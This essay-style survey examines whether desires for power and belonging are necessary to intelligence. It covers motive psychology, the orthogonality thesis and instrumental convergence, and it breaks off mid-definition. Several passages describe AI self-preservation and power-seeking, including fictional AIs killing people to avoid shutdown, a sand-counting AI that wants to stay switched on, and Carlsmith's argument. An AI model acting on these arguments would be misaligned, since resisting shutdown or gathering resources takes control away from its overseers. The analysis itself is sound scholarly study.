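# Whether desires for power, affiliation and belonging are necessary features of intelligence

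## What the question asks, and what power and belonging are as human motives

Human beings are intelligent, and they also want power (influence over one another), affiliation (close company) and belonging (a place in a group). Whether these desires are necessary features of intelligence or only of human beings is a question for psychology and the philosophy of mind, and the prospect of artificial minds has made it a practical one. If intelligence requires these desires, any mind as capable as a human one will have them, whatever its makers intended. Otherwise, a mind could reason as well as a person, or better, without wanting any of these things.

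Films have made two pictures of artificial minds familiar. In one, the machine seizes control. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts aboard after two of them discuss disconnecting it. Skynet, the military computer network of the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. In the other picture the machine longs for love or company. The operating system in *Her* (2013) falls in love with its owner, and the robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) searches for a way to win back the mother who abandoned him. To find the first picture natural, one has to think that a mind clever enough to run a spaceship or an army will object to taking orders. To find the second natural, one has to think that a mind clever enough to hold a conversation can be lonely. (The robot boy is an exception. His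 makers built the love in on purpose, and that story needs no assumption about intelligence at all.)

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. This definition does not cover what a mind uses that ability for, so some writers who tie intelligence to feeling or to the company of others would reject it. A drive, such as hunger, is a lasting disposition to seek some kind of outcome. It recurs without prompting and gives behaviour its direction.

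A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something only because it helps to get something else. A tenant who wants money only to pay the rent has an instrumental desire, which would disappear if the landlord waived the rent. A miser wants the money itself and would go on wanting it with no bills to pay. HAL's desire to control the ship is instrumental, because it wants control for the sake of the mission, which it tells the surviving astronaut is too important for him to jeopardise.

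The two kinds of desire can produce the same behaviour. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, describe a business person who joins a trade association to make contacts that will increase sales. This person does not care about the organisation or its members and does not lack company. Another member may have joined because he was lonely. An observer who only counted attendance at meetings could not tell which motive each member had.

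### Measuring the motives for power and affiliation

Psychologists use "desire for power" in a fairly specific sense, quite different from a fictional AI's drive to take over the world. It comes from work by the American psychologist David McClelland and his students on "implicit motives", which are dispositions, mostly outside a person's awareness, to find certain kinds of experience rewarding. Research has concentrated on three of them. According to Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), in *Implicit Motives*, people with a strong power motive enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others and dislike others having such an impact on them. People with a strong affiliation motive get satisfaction from making, keeping and repairing friendly relationships, and find separation painful. The achievement motive is a capacity to enjoy mastering a difficult task on one's own. The choice of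 these three was partly luck, as Schultheiss and Köllner admit, and hunger and sex could just as well have been included.

The power motive is a liking for influence over people, which they can have without dominating others. Schultheiss and Köllner describe a study in which members of an oppressed minority talked to members of the majority. Those with a strong power motive made fewer demands and adopted a warm, engaging style, which their listeners found memorable. The motive also differs from wanting power in the broad sense of being able to bring about what one wants, which money, tools or knowledge can also supply. A hermit with a large fortune and a good library would have plenty of power in the broad sense, but no influence over people to satisfy the motive.

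McClelland distrusted what people say about their own motives, so he looked for a method that didn't rely on asking them. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2010), in *Introduction*, trace his method to a hunger experiment that he and John Atkinson published in 1948. Participants who had either fasted for 16 hours or just eaten breakfast wrote stories about pictures suggestive of food. Only the hungry ones wrote about getting food and going without it. Later researchers used the same approach to study social motives. To arouse the power motive, David Winter played people charismatic speeches and gave a comparison group neutral travel reports. Dan McAdams, studying the desire for intimacy, compared stories from students at a party or a fraternity or sorority initiation with stories that students wrote in a classroom. Themes that appeared more often after arousal went into a scoring manual. The reasoning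 is that a person who produces many such themes without arousal must already have a strong motive.

In the modern version, the Picture Story Exercise, a participant spends about five minutes on each of four to eight pictures of people in social situations. *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013) sets out the scoring rules that most researchers now use, which Winter devised. A scorer marks power when a character acts forcefully, controls or persuades someone, gives unsolicited help or advice, cares about fame, or stirs strong feelings in others without sharing them. The signs of affiliation are warmth within a relationship, sadness at a rift and a wish to mend it, doing things together as companions, and caring for someone. Achievement covers praise for good work, winning, unique accomplishments and distress at failure.

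Schultheiss gives a short example of scoring, using a story about a ship's captain. The captain is famous for saving his crew after a collision with a reef, which counts as power, and is highly accomplished, which counts as achievement. A passenger tries to persuade the captain to let him travel free, which also counts as power, because he misses his wife and children in Europe, which counts as affiliation. Trained scorers need 20 to 30 minutes for one participant's stories. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) reports that language models trained on about 85,000 sentences closely matched human scoring and cut the time by over 99 per cent.

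Two people scoring the measure usually agree, with correlations above .75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same person's scores are less consistent over time. They correlate at .71 after a day, .52 after a month and .37 after a year, which is low for something supposed to be a lasting disposition. Schultheiss and Köllner reply that a person's pattern of reactions to particular pictures is steadier than the total score, and that one group of researchers found the pattern still recognisable after 18 months.

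Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 people and found that story scores barely correlate with questionnaire answers about the same motive. The correlation was about .12 for affiliation and .14 for achievement, and for power it was .04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both measures still predict behaviour, but of different kinds, so the low correlations don't show that the stories measure little. In one study that Schultheiss and Köllner cite, researchers filmed people talking with an experimenter. Story scores for affiliation predicted nonverbal friendliness, such as smiling, while questionnaire scores predicted friendly talk, such as confiding something personal. A person can therefore sincerely deny any interest in power and be mistaken.

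Researchers have also looked for hormones linked to these motives. In men with a strong power motive, testosterone tends to rise after winning a contest and fall after losing one. In women with a strong power motive, estradiol, another sex hormone, seems to follow the same pattern. Affiliation may be linked to progesterone. Women taking oral contraceptives, which contain a form of it, had higher affiliation scores than other women or men. *Stress, rejection, and hormones*, a later paper, cites as further support an experiment in which women who did a closeness-building task in pairs showed a rise in progesterone compared with a control group.

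The evidence for these links is weaker than it once looked. Pekarek, Hinzmann and colleagues followed a larger sample over time with better hormone tests and could not reproduce most of the associations reported in a 2003 study (*Motives and gonadal steroid hormones across the menstrual cycle*, 2025). Schultheiss, who led the 2003 study, co-wrote the 2025 paper. The findings about winning and losing contests come from separate research.

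### The need to belong

Story scores are good for comparing one person with another, but Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary wanted to know what all people have in common. In *The Need to Belong* (1995), they proposed that human beings have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive and significant relationships. On their account, people want frequent, pleasant contact with a few others within a stable bond of mutual concern, and neither the contact nor the bond is enough alone.

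To count as fundamental, in their view, a motive has to meet nine conditions:

- It produces effects readily in all but adverse conditions.
- It affects emotion.
- It directs thinking.
- Frustrating it leads to ill effects on health or adjustment, beyond passing distress.
- It prompts behaviour aimed at satisfying it, which slackens once the person has enough.
- It is present in all people.
- It does not derive from some other motive.
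- It influences many kinds of behaviour.
- It has implications beyond individual psychology, for instance in history or economics.

The fourth condition separates a need from a want. Baumeister and Leary also named findings that would count against their hypothesis, such as many people living happy and healthy lives in isolation.

They judged that the evidence met most of the conditions. People form bonds easily, including in unpleasant circumstances, and resist breaking them even when nothing practical is at stake. Four decades after the Second World War, the strongest ties among American veterans were between men who had fought together and lost comrades. People who lack close ties have more physical and mental illness, though most of that evidence is correlational. The evidence that people stop seeking new friends once they have enough was suggestive but unsystematic. They considered the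 case for the seventh condition the weakest, because it is hard to show that a motive does not derive from another. They also suggested that the need for power may derive from the need to belong, in which case the two would not be separate desires.

Leary later criticized the name. He and Gabriel point out that nobody "belongs" to a best friend, although acceptance by individuals matters as much in this research as membership of groups. They also stress that some efforts to belong, such as the business person's at the trade association, do not come from the need.

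### Learned, evolved or both

McClelland at first thought that motives such as power and affiliation were learned rather than evolved. Stanton, Hall and Schultheiss (2010), in *Properties of Motive-Specific Incentives*, reconstruct the theory that he and his colleagues published in 1953, which treats a motive as a learned association. When pleasure follows a cue, such as a difficult task, the cue itself becomes attractive in time. McClelland and his colleagues meant the theory to cover power and affiliation as well as achievement. In Observer's *Psych Today*, his former colleague Joel Weinberger recalls that McClelland still believed in 1971 that motives were completely learned, and later came to think that they had a biological and genetic component which learning could affect. McClelland's later view, as Thrash and Elliot (2002) summarise it, places the roots of these motives in midbrain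 structures that reflect an inheritance humans share with other animals.

The older view persists. Illinois State University's *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a textbook in which the psychologist Reeve writes that no one is born with a need for achievement, affiliation or power. Yet the same textbook treats relatedness, which is similar to belonging, as universal and inborn.

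Schultheiss and Köllner think the motives rest on systems that evolved to deal with recurrent problems of survival, such as getting along with others and finding a place in a hierarchy, and that experience adjusts those systems in each person. One long-term study fits this view. It found that people whose parents had tolerated their aggressive and sexual behaviour at age five tended to have stronger power motives in middle adulthood. But there is little research on how the motives develop. Baumeister and Leary called it "plausible (but unproven)" that the need to belong is part of human biological inheritance.

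Evolution probably gave humans the capacity to enjoy influence and company, and upbringing helps determine how strongly each person seeks them. The argument that these desires come from human evolution and not from intelligence depends only on the first of these claims.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

Someone who calls these desires necessary to intelligence may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence.

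The conceptual claim, which philosophers call a constitutive claim, is that a desire for power or belonging is part of what intelligence is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. One coherent description of an intelligent mind without the desire would refute this claim, even if no such mind exists. Defining intelligence as an ability does not settle the matter, because it might be impossible to have the ability without the desire.

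The instrumental claim is that any capable agent would have reason to pursue power or allies as a means to many other goals, rather than for their own sake. Whether this is true depends on what agents want and the circumstances in which they act.

The developmental claim is that intelligence cannot arise without the desire. For example, a child who took no interest in people might never learn to speak or reason. Even if so, an adult might later lose that interest and still be able to reason. The claim can be about human children or about anything that learns, but evidence about children bears directly only on the first version.

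The remaining claim, the historical one, is that the desires merely came with intelligence in our species. This is hardly a claim of necessity, but it is easy to move from it to one of the others without noticing.

If Baumeister and Leary are right that people everywhere seek lasting bonds, and that those who lack them fall ill and think less clearly, that is an important fact about human beings, but it does not establish the conceptual claim that wanting such bonds is part of what intelligence is. Everyone who has proved a theorem had a liver, and liver failure can cause severe confusion, but nobody concludes that a liver is part of what intelligence is. The instrumental claim would not follow either, because a being that stayed well on its own would lack that particular reason to seek company, though it might have others. Adults who decline in isolation had already learned to think, so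 their decline does not show that learning to think requires wanting company. Leary and Gabriel remark that a species otherwise identical to ours but without this motive would behave quite differently, but that leaves open whether it would reason any worse.

Refuting one claim does not refute the rest. A philosopher who describes a coherent, intelligent mind with no desire for power has refuted the conceptual claim, but that mind might still gather power as a means to getting what it does want.

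## The argument that these desires come from human evolution, not from intelligence

Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have all put forward, in their own words, a short argument against the conceptual claim, the claim that wanting power or company is part of what intelligence is. It goes like this:

1. We know high intelligence mainly from one species, our own.
2. Natural selection gave that species its drives for power, affiliation and belonging, because they helped its members to survive and reproduce.
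3. Intelligence is a capacity to reach goals, and does not itself supply them.
4. So these drives are no part of the concept of intelligence.

Step 1 explains why the drives seem to belong to intelligence, just as a child who has met only one dog, which barks at the postman, may think that doing so is part of being a dog. Step 2 explains how the drives and intelligence could both have arisen in humans without either requiring the other. But a trait that evolved can still be essential to intelligence. Human memory also evolved by natural selection, and that doesn't show that a mind could be intelligent without remembering anything. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

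### Pinker, Zador and LeCun, and Bryson on the desire for power

The best-known version of this argument comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argues that reasoning is a kind of computation, whereas purpose is a kind of control, in which a system compares the current state of things with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat has a purpose in this sense but almost no reasoning, and turning the dial changes its goal without changing how it works. In human brains, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker attributes this combination to natural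 selection, which is a competitive process. He thinks it is a mistake to treat these goals, which come from a circuit in one primate's brain, as part of the nature of intelligence.

According to Shermer, Pinker also suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Taken literally, this repeats the mistake of projecting human traits onto AI, because there is no reason to expect a mind without primate ancestors to resemble either sex.

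In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, is an adaptation that helps an animal survive but does not generate any drive to dominate. They think people confuse intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain social rank and leave more offspring. AI systems, they argue, never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve even a survival instinct. The comparison with horns is slightly flawed, since in many species the males have horns largely for fighting one another. Still, the urge to fight does not come from the horns, since cattle bred without them still butt.

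The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes this argument in several papers. Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*, blames much confusion about AI on the "mistaken belief that intelligence implies agency". She defines intelligence more broadly than most, as the capacity to act appropriately, in real time, in response to a perceived environment. Calculators do arithmetic, which people normally think takes intelligence, without setting any goals of their own. Plants do pursue their own goals, but nobody holds them responsible for what they do. The calculator example shows that some problem-solving needs no drives, but a calculator solves only one kind of problem, so someone could accept the example and still think that *general* intelligence needs drives.

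In *Machines Aren't Thinking "About" Anything*, Edward Slingerland (2015), a scholar of Chinese thought, traces the desires to win, dominate and control to natural selection. He also claims that AI has no goals at all, and compares it to a very versatile screwdriver. That claim goes further than the evolutionary argument requires, and it has become harder to defend. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy.

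Bryson's later papers deal with belonging as well as power. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) argues that a mind, however intelligent, need not compete socially, seek acceptance by an in-group or want status. She imagines bolting a bomb, a camera and a timer onto a robot, so that it blows up if the camera has seen nobody for ten minutes. A person in that position would be desperate for company, but the robot might behave exactly as before. If it could reason about its situation, it might make shorter-term plans. It still would not feel fear or panic at being alone, because intelligence alone does not produce an aversion to solitude.

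Bryson (2016) concedes in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that a dominance structure may be an inevitable part of the selective process for minds that evolved, and she attributes a longing for higher status to all evolved social vertebrates. If so, the desire for status is not peculiar to human history, and intelligent aliens who evolved in groups would probably have it too. It would still be a feature of evolved social animals, and the designers of an artificial mind could leave it out.

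### Yudkowsky and Soares on friendship, love and curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to the desires people are proud of in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They guess that people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe because our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model of other people's. Imagining themselves in another's place then began to affect their own feelings. An AI has no toes and no similar brain to use as a model, so it has to learn what hurts people as a fact about the outside world.

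On this account, friendship is a remote result of the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love a result of human mating patterns. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved loyalty in proportion to shared ancestry, 50 per cent for one relative and 12.5 per cent for another, with no general goodwill toward strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the real history is probably more complicated than their story.

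They compare an emotionless AI to a robot arm. Someone who had studied only biological arms might expect every arm to have soft skin and vessels full of oxygen-rich fluid. Human arms have blood for good reasons, but those reasons mostly concern what could easily evolve. A robot arm runs on electricity and works without blood.

This comparison does not answer someone who accepts that natural selection gave us our drives but still insists that thinking depends on them, as a human arm depends on its blood. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that emotions do useful and sometimes critical work in the human brain, but they deny that only those emotions could do it.

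Yudkowsky and Soares work through the example of curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement. They argue that an intelligent mind has to investigate unfamiliar things but does not have to enjoy it. It can estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, which decision theorists call the value of information, and investigate when the estimate is high enough. One might object that no such estimate would justify digging up an odd-looking patch of ground, so only a curious mind would find treasure buried there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans feel odd patches are worth investigating because of past cases in which investigating proved useful. A mind without that feeling could study those cases and adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom, and of investigating discoloured soil when doing so takes little effort.

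They also describe a mind that wants 200 strange things, none of them human, and adds them up into a score. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × S(*o*)

is largest. Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and S(*o*) is its score. What the mind believes about its actions goes into P, and what it wants goes into S. When an action turns out worse than expected, the mind corrects P and needs no painful feeling to make it do so. Someone could replace S with a different set of wants, and the mind would be as good at predicting as before.

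Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument about curiosity also applies to friendship, but they don't explain how. Friends help in trouble, pass on news and share risks. The business person at the trade association made contacts by calculating how useful they would be, and a mind that conducted all its relationships that way would have allies but no affiliation motive.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that calculation is the most efficient way to do what curiosity does. This is plausible for a mind with ample computing power, but the argument is weakest for more limited minds, which may need shortcuts. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that our ancestors evolved feelings like curiosity before they were clever enough to solve the problems by explicit reasoning. Still, a mind that needs shortcuts wouldn't necessarily need the same ones humans have.

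### One premise and two conclusions about danger

Pinker concludes that there is little to fear from AI. He argues that even an AI that wanted power would be helpless unless people worked to give it control of the machinery it needed. He also doesn't worry about an AI that does harm in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He expects that engineers able to build such a system would test it before handing over control, and that an AI brilliant enough to be dangerous would not misunderstand its instructions so stupidly. He adds that AI systems were narrow and brittle, which was a fair description in 2019 but no longer is.

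In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also separate goals from intelligence, and they reach the conclusion in the title. They argue that a mind without human drives would also lack human kindness, so it would not have that reason to spare anyone. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* explains that they expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to know perfectly well what people want, but worry that it will not care.

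Pinker's premise that being smart is not the same as wanting something counts against him, because it implies that an AI can understand that the townspeople want to stay dry without wanting it too. He can still argue that engineers will test AI carefully, but the nature of intelligence doesn't support that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares also need a further premise, since an indifferent mind might leave people alone. To show that such a mind would be dangerous, they must argue that it would have reason to take what people need, which depends on whether power is useful for almost any goal.

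### Hume, the orthogonality thesis and the space of possible minds

The idea that goals lie outside intelligence is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that people use reason to discover facts and the relations between ideas, but that reason alone cannot move them to act. Someone who learns that the house is on fire runs outside only because he also wants to live. Hume called reason the slave of the passions and wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger would not be contrary to reason. He thought that people are naturally sociable, but he attributed this to their passions.

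Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar claim about artificial minds, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.) The thesis is that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent AI might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Such an AI would not value power, company or even its own survival for its own sake.

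Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold complicated goals. To have a goal at all, a system may need to connect that goal to how it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view of motivation. Some philosophers reject that view and hold that certain beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, can motivate by themselves. Bostrom replies that a mind could have some other desire strong enough to override such beliefs, or could be highly intelligent without forming them. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose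 agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Monday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

A single coherent example of an intelligent agent without these desires would refute the claim that they are conceptually necessary for intelligence, so the argument against that claim does not need the full orthogonality thesis, which covers nearly every goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, and begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that would need infinite computing power. AIXI learns to maximise whatever reward it receives, and its definition does not require the reward to have anything to do with dominance or friendship.

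In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot. Bostrom adds that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours on this map, and seem vastly different to us only because we are used to measuring on the human scale. He also quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently took the woman to be attractive in herself, and did not ask whether a giant insect would find her so. People who assume that any intelligent mind would want power make much the same mistake.

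The map of possible minds is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is based on the assumption that minds far from the human dot are possible. Someone who believes that thinking requires bodily needs, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen do in different ways, would draw a smaller map.

### Why people see human desires in machines

If the desires are no part of intelligence, why do so many people expect to find them together? Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007), propose three causes of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human:

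- Knowledge about people comes to mind easily, and we apply it to whatever seems to fit.
- We want to explain and understand what other agents do.
- We want social contact, so lonely people should be more inclined to find a human mind in a pet or a machine.

A desire for company in the observer can thus help to produce the belief that the machine desires company.

Experiments support the idea that people anthropomorphise partly because they wish to understand. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, describes this wish as part of a basic motive to master one's environment. In five studies, people anthropomorphised more when the researchers strengthened that motive, for instance by making a non-human agent seem unpredictable. This may be one reason why people so easily credit a computer that behaves oddly with a will of its own.

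People attribute intentions and feelings to things on very little evidence. Freire and colleagues cite a classic animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers saw triangles and circles chasing, fearing and escaping one another. They also describe an evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator did our ancestors far less harm than the opposite mistake. Language models also converse fluently, which until recently only people could do, and users may still attribute intentions and feelings to them even when they know they are talking to a computer.

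All this makes the charge of projection plausible, but explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. A lonely man may think his neighbour wants company because he wants it himself, and the neighbour may be lonely too. Freire and colleagues say their account does not make every psychological description of an AI mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite error, which they call mechanomorphism, of assuming that an AI must be cold and unfeeling because a lawnmower is. Someone who is confident that machines could never want anything may be making this error.

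### Whether one example is enough

Step 1 of the argument may seem to undermine step 4, because if we know high intelligence mainly from human beings, we may have no basis for talking about intelligence apart from them. Arthur Schopenhauer raised this objection against Immanuel Kant in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840). Kant had claimed that the moral law holds for all rational beings, of whom humans might be only one kind. Schopenhauer answered that we know reason only as a property of the human race, and that speaking of rational beings apart from humans is like speaking of heavy beings apart from bodies.

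However, if one example is too few to show that reason can exist without the human drives, it is also too few to show that reason requires them. Schopenhauer's comparison with weight doesn't support his view either. We can explain why only bodies have weight, since weight is gravity's pull on mass. For the comparison to hold, he would need a similar explanation of why only creatures that want power or company can reason.

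In 1700, people knew sustained flight only in animals. They could have concluded that whatever flies must be alive. To conceive of a flying machine, they needed an idea of what flight does that left out feathers and appetite, and the definition of intelligence as an ability is meant to do the same for thinking. (Humans are also no longer the only example. Many animals solve problems, and language models solve them across many fields.)

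Schopenhauer thought that the intellect serves the will and so does not set our goals, but he would have doubted that an intellect could exist without a will. If he was right, a thinking thing must want something, but it need not want power, affiliation or belonging, since a mind that wanted only to count sand would meet that condition.

### Whether intelligence brings moral sensitivity with it

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to what matters for knowledge may depend on each other. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) describes his argument, which cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If Railton is right, a system that became generally intelligent would probably acquire moral sensitivity in the process, and it would be hard to remove without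 damaging the system's other abilities. He does not claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence. Moral sensitivity is not the same as a need to belong, but if intelligence usually brought concern for others with it, at least one social motive would not be merely a product of human evolution.

Dung's own summary of the paper adds an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, are clearer exceptions, since they supported Nazism enthusiastically. But even if no great scientist had supported Nazism, that would be little evidence about minds in general, because the scientists were human and had human sympathies that their intelligence could build on.

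Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers even if its only final goal were to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. Dung acknowledges that people do revise their final goals. One of his answers is that our most basic goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that people don't reason themselves out of these.

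Dung credits the mathematician Olle Häggström with another argument that intelligence leads to goodness. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them. If internalism is also true, meaning that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it, the superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

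Dung answers that internalism is a claim about when to call something a moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting". The same reply works for belonging. One could refuse to say that a machine "really understands" friendship unless it wants friends, but it might still predict how friends behave better than any human can.

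Dung's distinction deals with the claim that intelligence must bring good motives. It is less effective against Railton's suggestion that the two usually develop together, because distinguishing two things does not show how often they occur apart. On this point, Dung turns to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximize a reward they have specified. Almost any reward will work, including a game score, and a system may become superhuman at collecting points by going round in circles endlessly. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose the reward as freely when training a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they could not, general ability would place some limits on goals.

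### Possible minds and likely ones

Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent mind a chosen goal might be very difficult in practice. That difficulty does not affect the conceptual claim, but it matters a great deal for predicting what real AI systems will be like.

Zador and LeCun predict that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world, because it did not evolve. But this rules out only one cause of the desire, and there may be others. Developers might put the desire in on purpose, as they do in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, or training might produce it as natural selection did. Bostrom points out that a computer copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. Bryson mentions a school of thought which holds that engineers can get the kind of intelligence they want only by following the biological pattern,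 including social striving, but in 2016 she could find no evidence for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to care about friendship as people do, largely because a mind could work in so many other ways. But the number of possible minds doesn't determine how likely each kind is. Most books make sense because people write them, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. Similarly, people build AI systems, and they build language models from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that such systems might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

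## Whether any capable agent would want power as a means

A mind with no inborn desire for power could still have a reason to acquire it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It would count faster with more cameras and computers, and it could not count at all if somebody switched it off, so it would want to acquire more equipment and stay switched on.

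The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any capable AI would reason like this. Bostrom's 2012 paper calls the claim instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. He lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Neither he nor Omohundro made much of power as such, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most or all of these things are forms of power or ways to get it. "Power" here has the broad sense of being able to bring about what one wants. (Omohundro's title is a little misleading, since he describes instrumental desires and not drives like hunger.)

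The idea that some things are useful whatever one wants is older than AI. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, traces it through several philosophers, including John Rawls, who based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods" that a rational person would want under any conception of a good life. Rawls used the idea to argue that people with different aims could agree on fair institutions, while Bostrom uses it to argue that an AI with a harmless aim might take everything. Sharadin thinks that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two he considers supports Bostrom's conclusion.

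### The coffee robot and the objection from evolution

The standard example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, another page of the supplement to their book, to answer the objection that AI systems will lack our evolved drives. The robot must cross a street, and it avoids walking in front of a truck because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were smashed. Humans have a survival instinct that keeps them alive while they pursue other things, but the robot can protect itself by planning, without any fear of death.

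The coffee robot example gives only limited support to the claim that any capable agent would want power. The robot has a reason to avoid trucks only until it delivers the coffee. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, but stopping to acquire a power station would delay the robot's delivery.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more careful version of the argument, restricted to highly capable systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and whose model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. He argues that if such a system plans in pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, we should expect by default that it will also seek power in ways they did not intend. Power is almost by definition useful for achieving objectives, and a system of this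 kind can recognize that.

Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying hidden, and the seekers only for seeing them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, yet both learned to take control of them. The hiders learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get in. It is unclear how much planning these agents did, but they did not need to value the ramps for their own sake to learn to control them.

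Carlsmith says that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, though its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. The AI might plan cleverly towards this goal without ever considering hacking into more computers to achieve it better. Carlsmith suspects such a system would be hard to build, since it would have to overlook useful plans that it could understand. But he allows that it is possible, so even on his view a capable planner does not have to want power.

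One objection is that most people are capable planners but do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances: other people are about as capable as they are, law and conscience restrain them, and seeking power is rarely worth the effort. Most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars, even though few try to found a billion-dollar company.

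Carlsmith also answers the objection, raised by Pinker, Zador and LeCun, that power-seeking is a product of evolution. He replies that some versions of it miss the argument, which is that power is useful for pursuing goals whatever produced the agent, not that AI systems will seek power because humans do. He takes more seriously a stronger version, which is that evolution often selected for power-seeking and was never directed at preventing it, whereas engineers can train against it, and this may not be very hard.

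This answer refutes the inference from "AI did not evolve" to "AI will not seek power", but it does not challenge Pinker's premise. A planner can collect resources because they are useful without having an alpha male's psychology, and Carlsmith does not suggest otherwise.

### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the argument into mathematics, partly in response to the charge that it was anthropomorphism. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of situations, called states. At each step it chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function gives every state a score, and represents the agent's goal. They define the power of a state as

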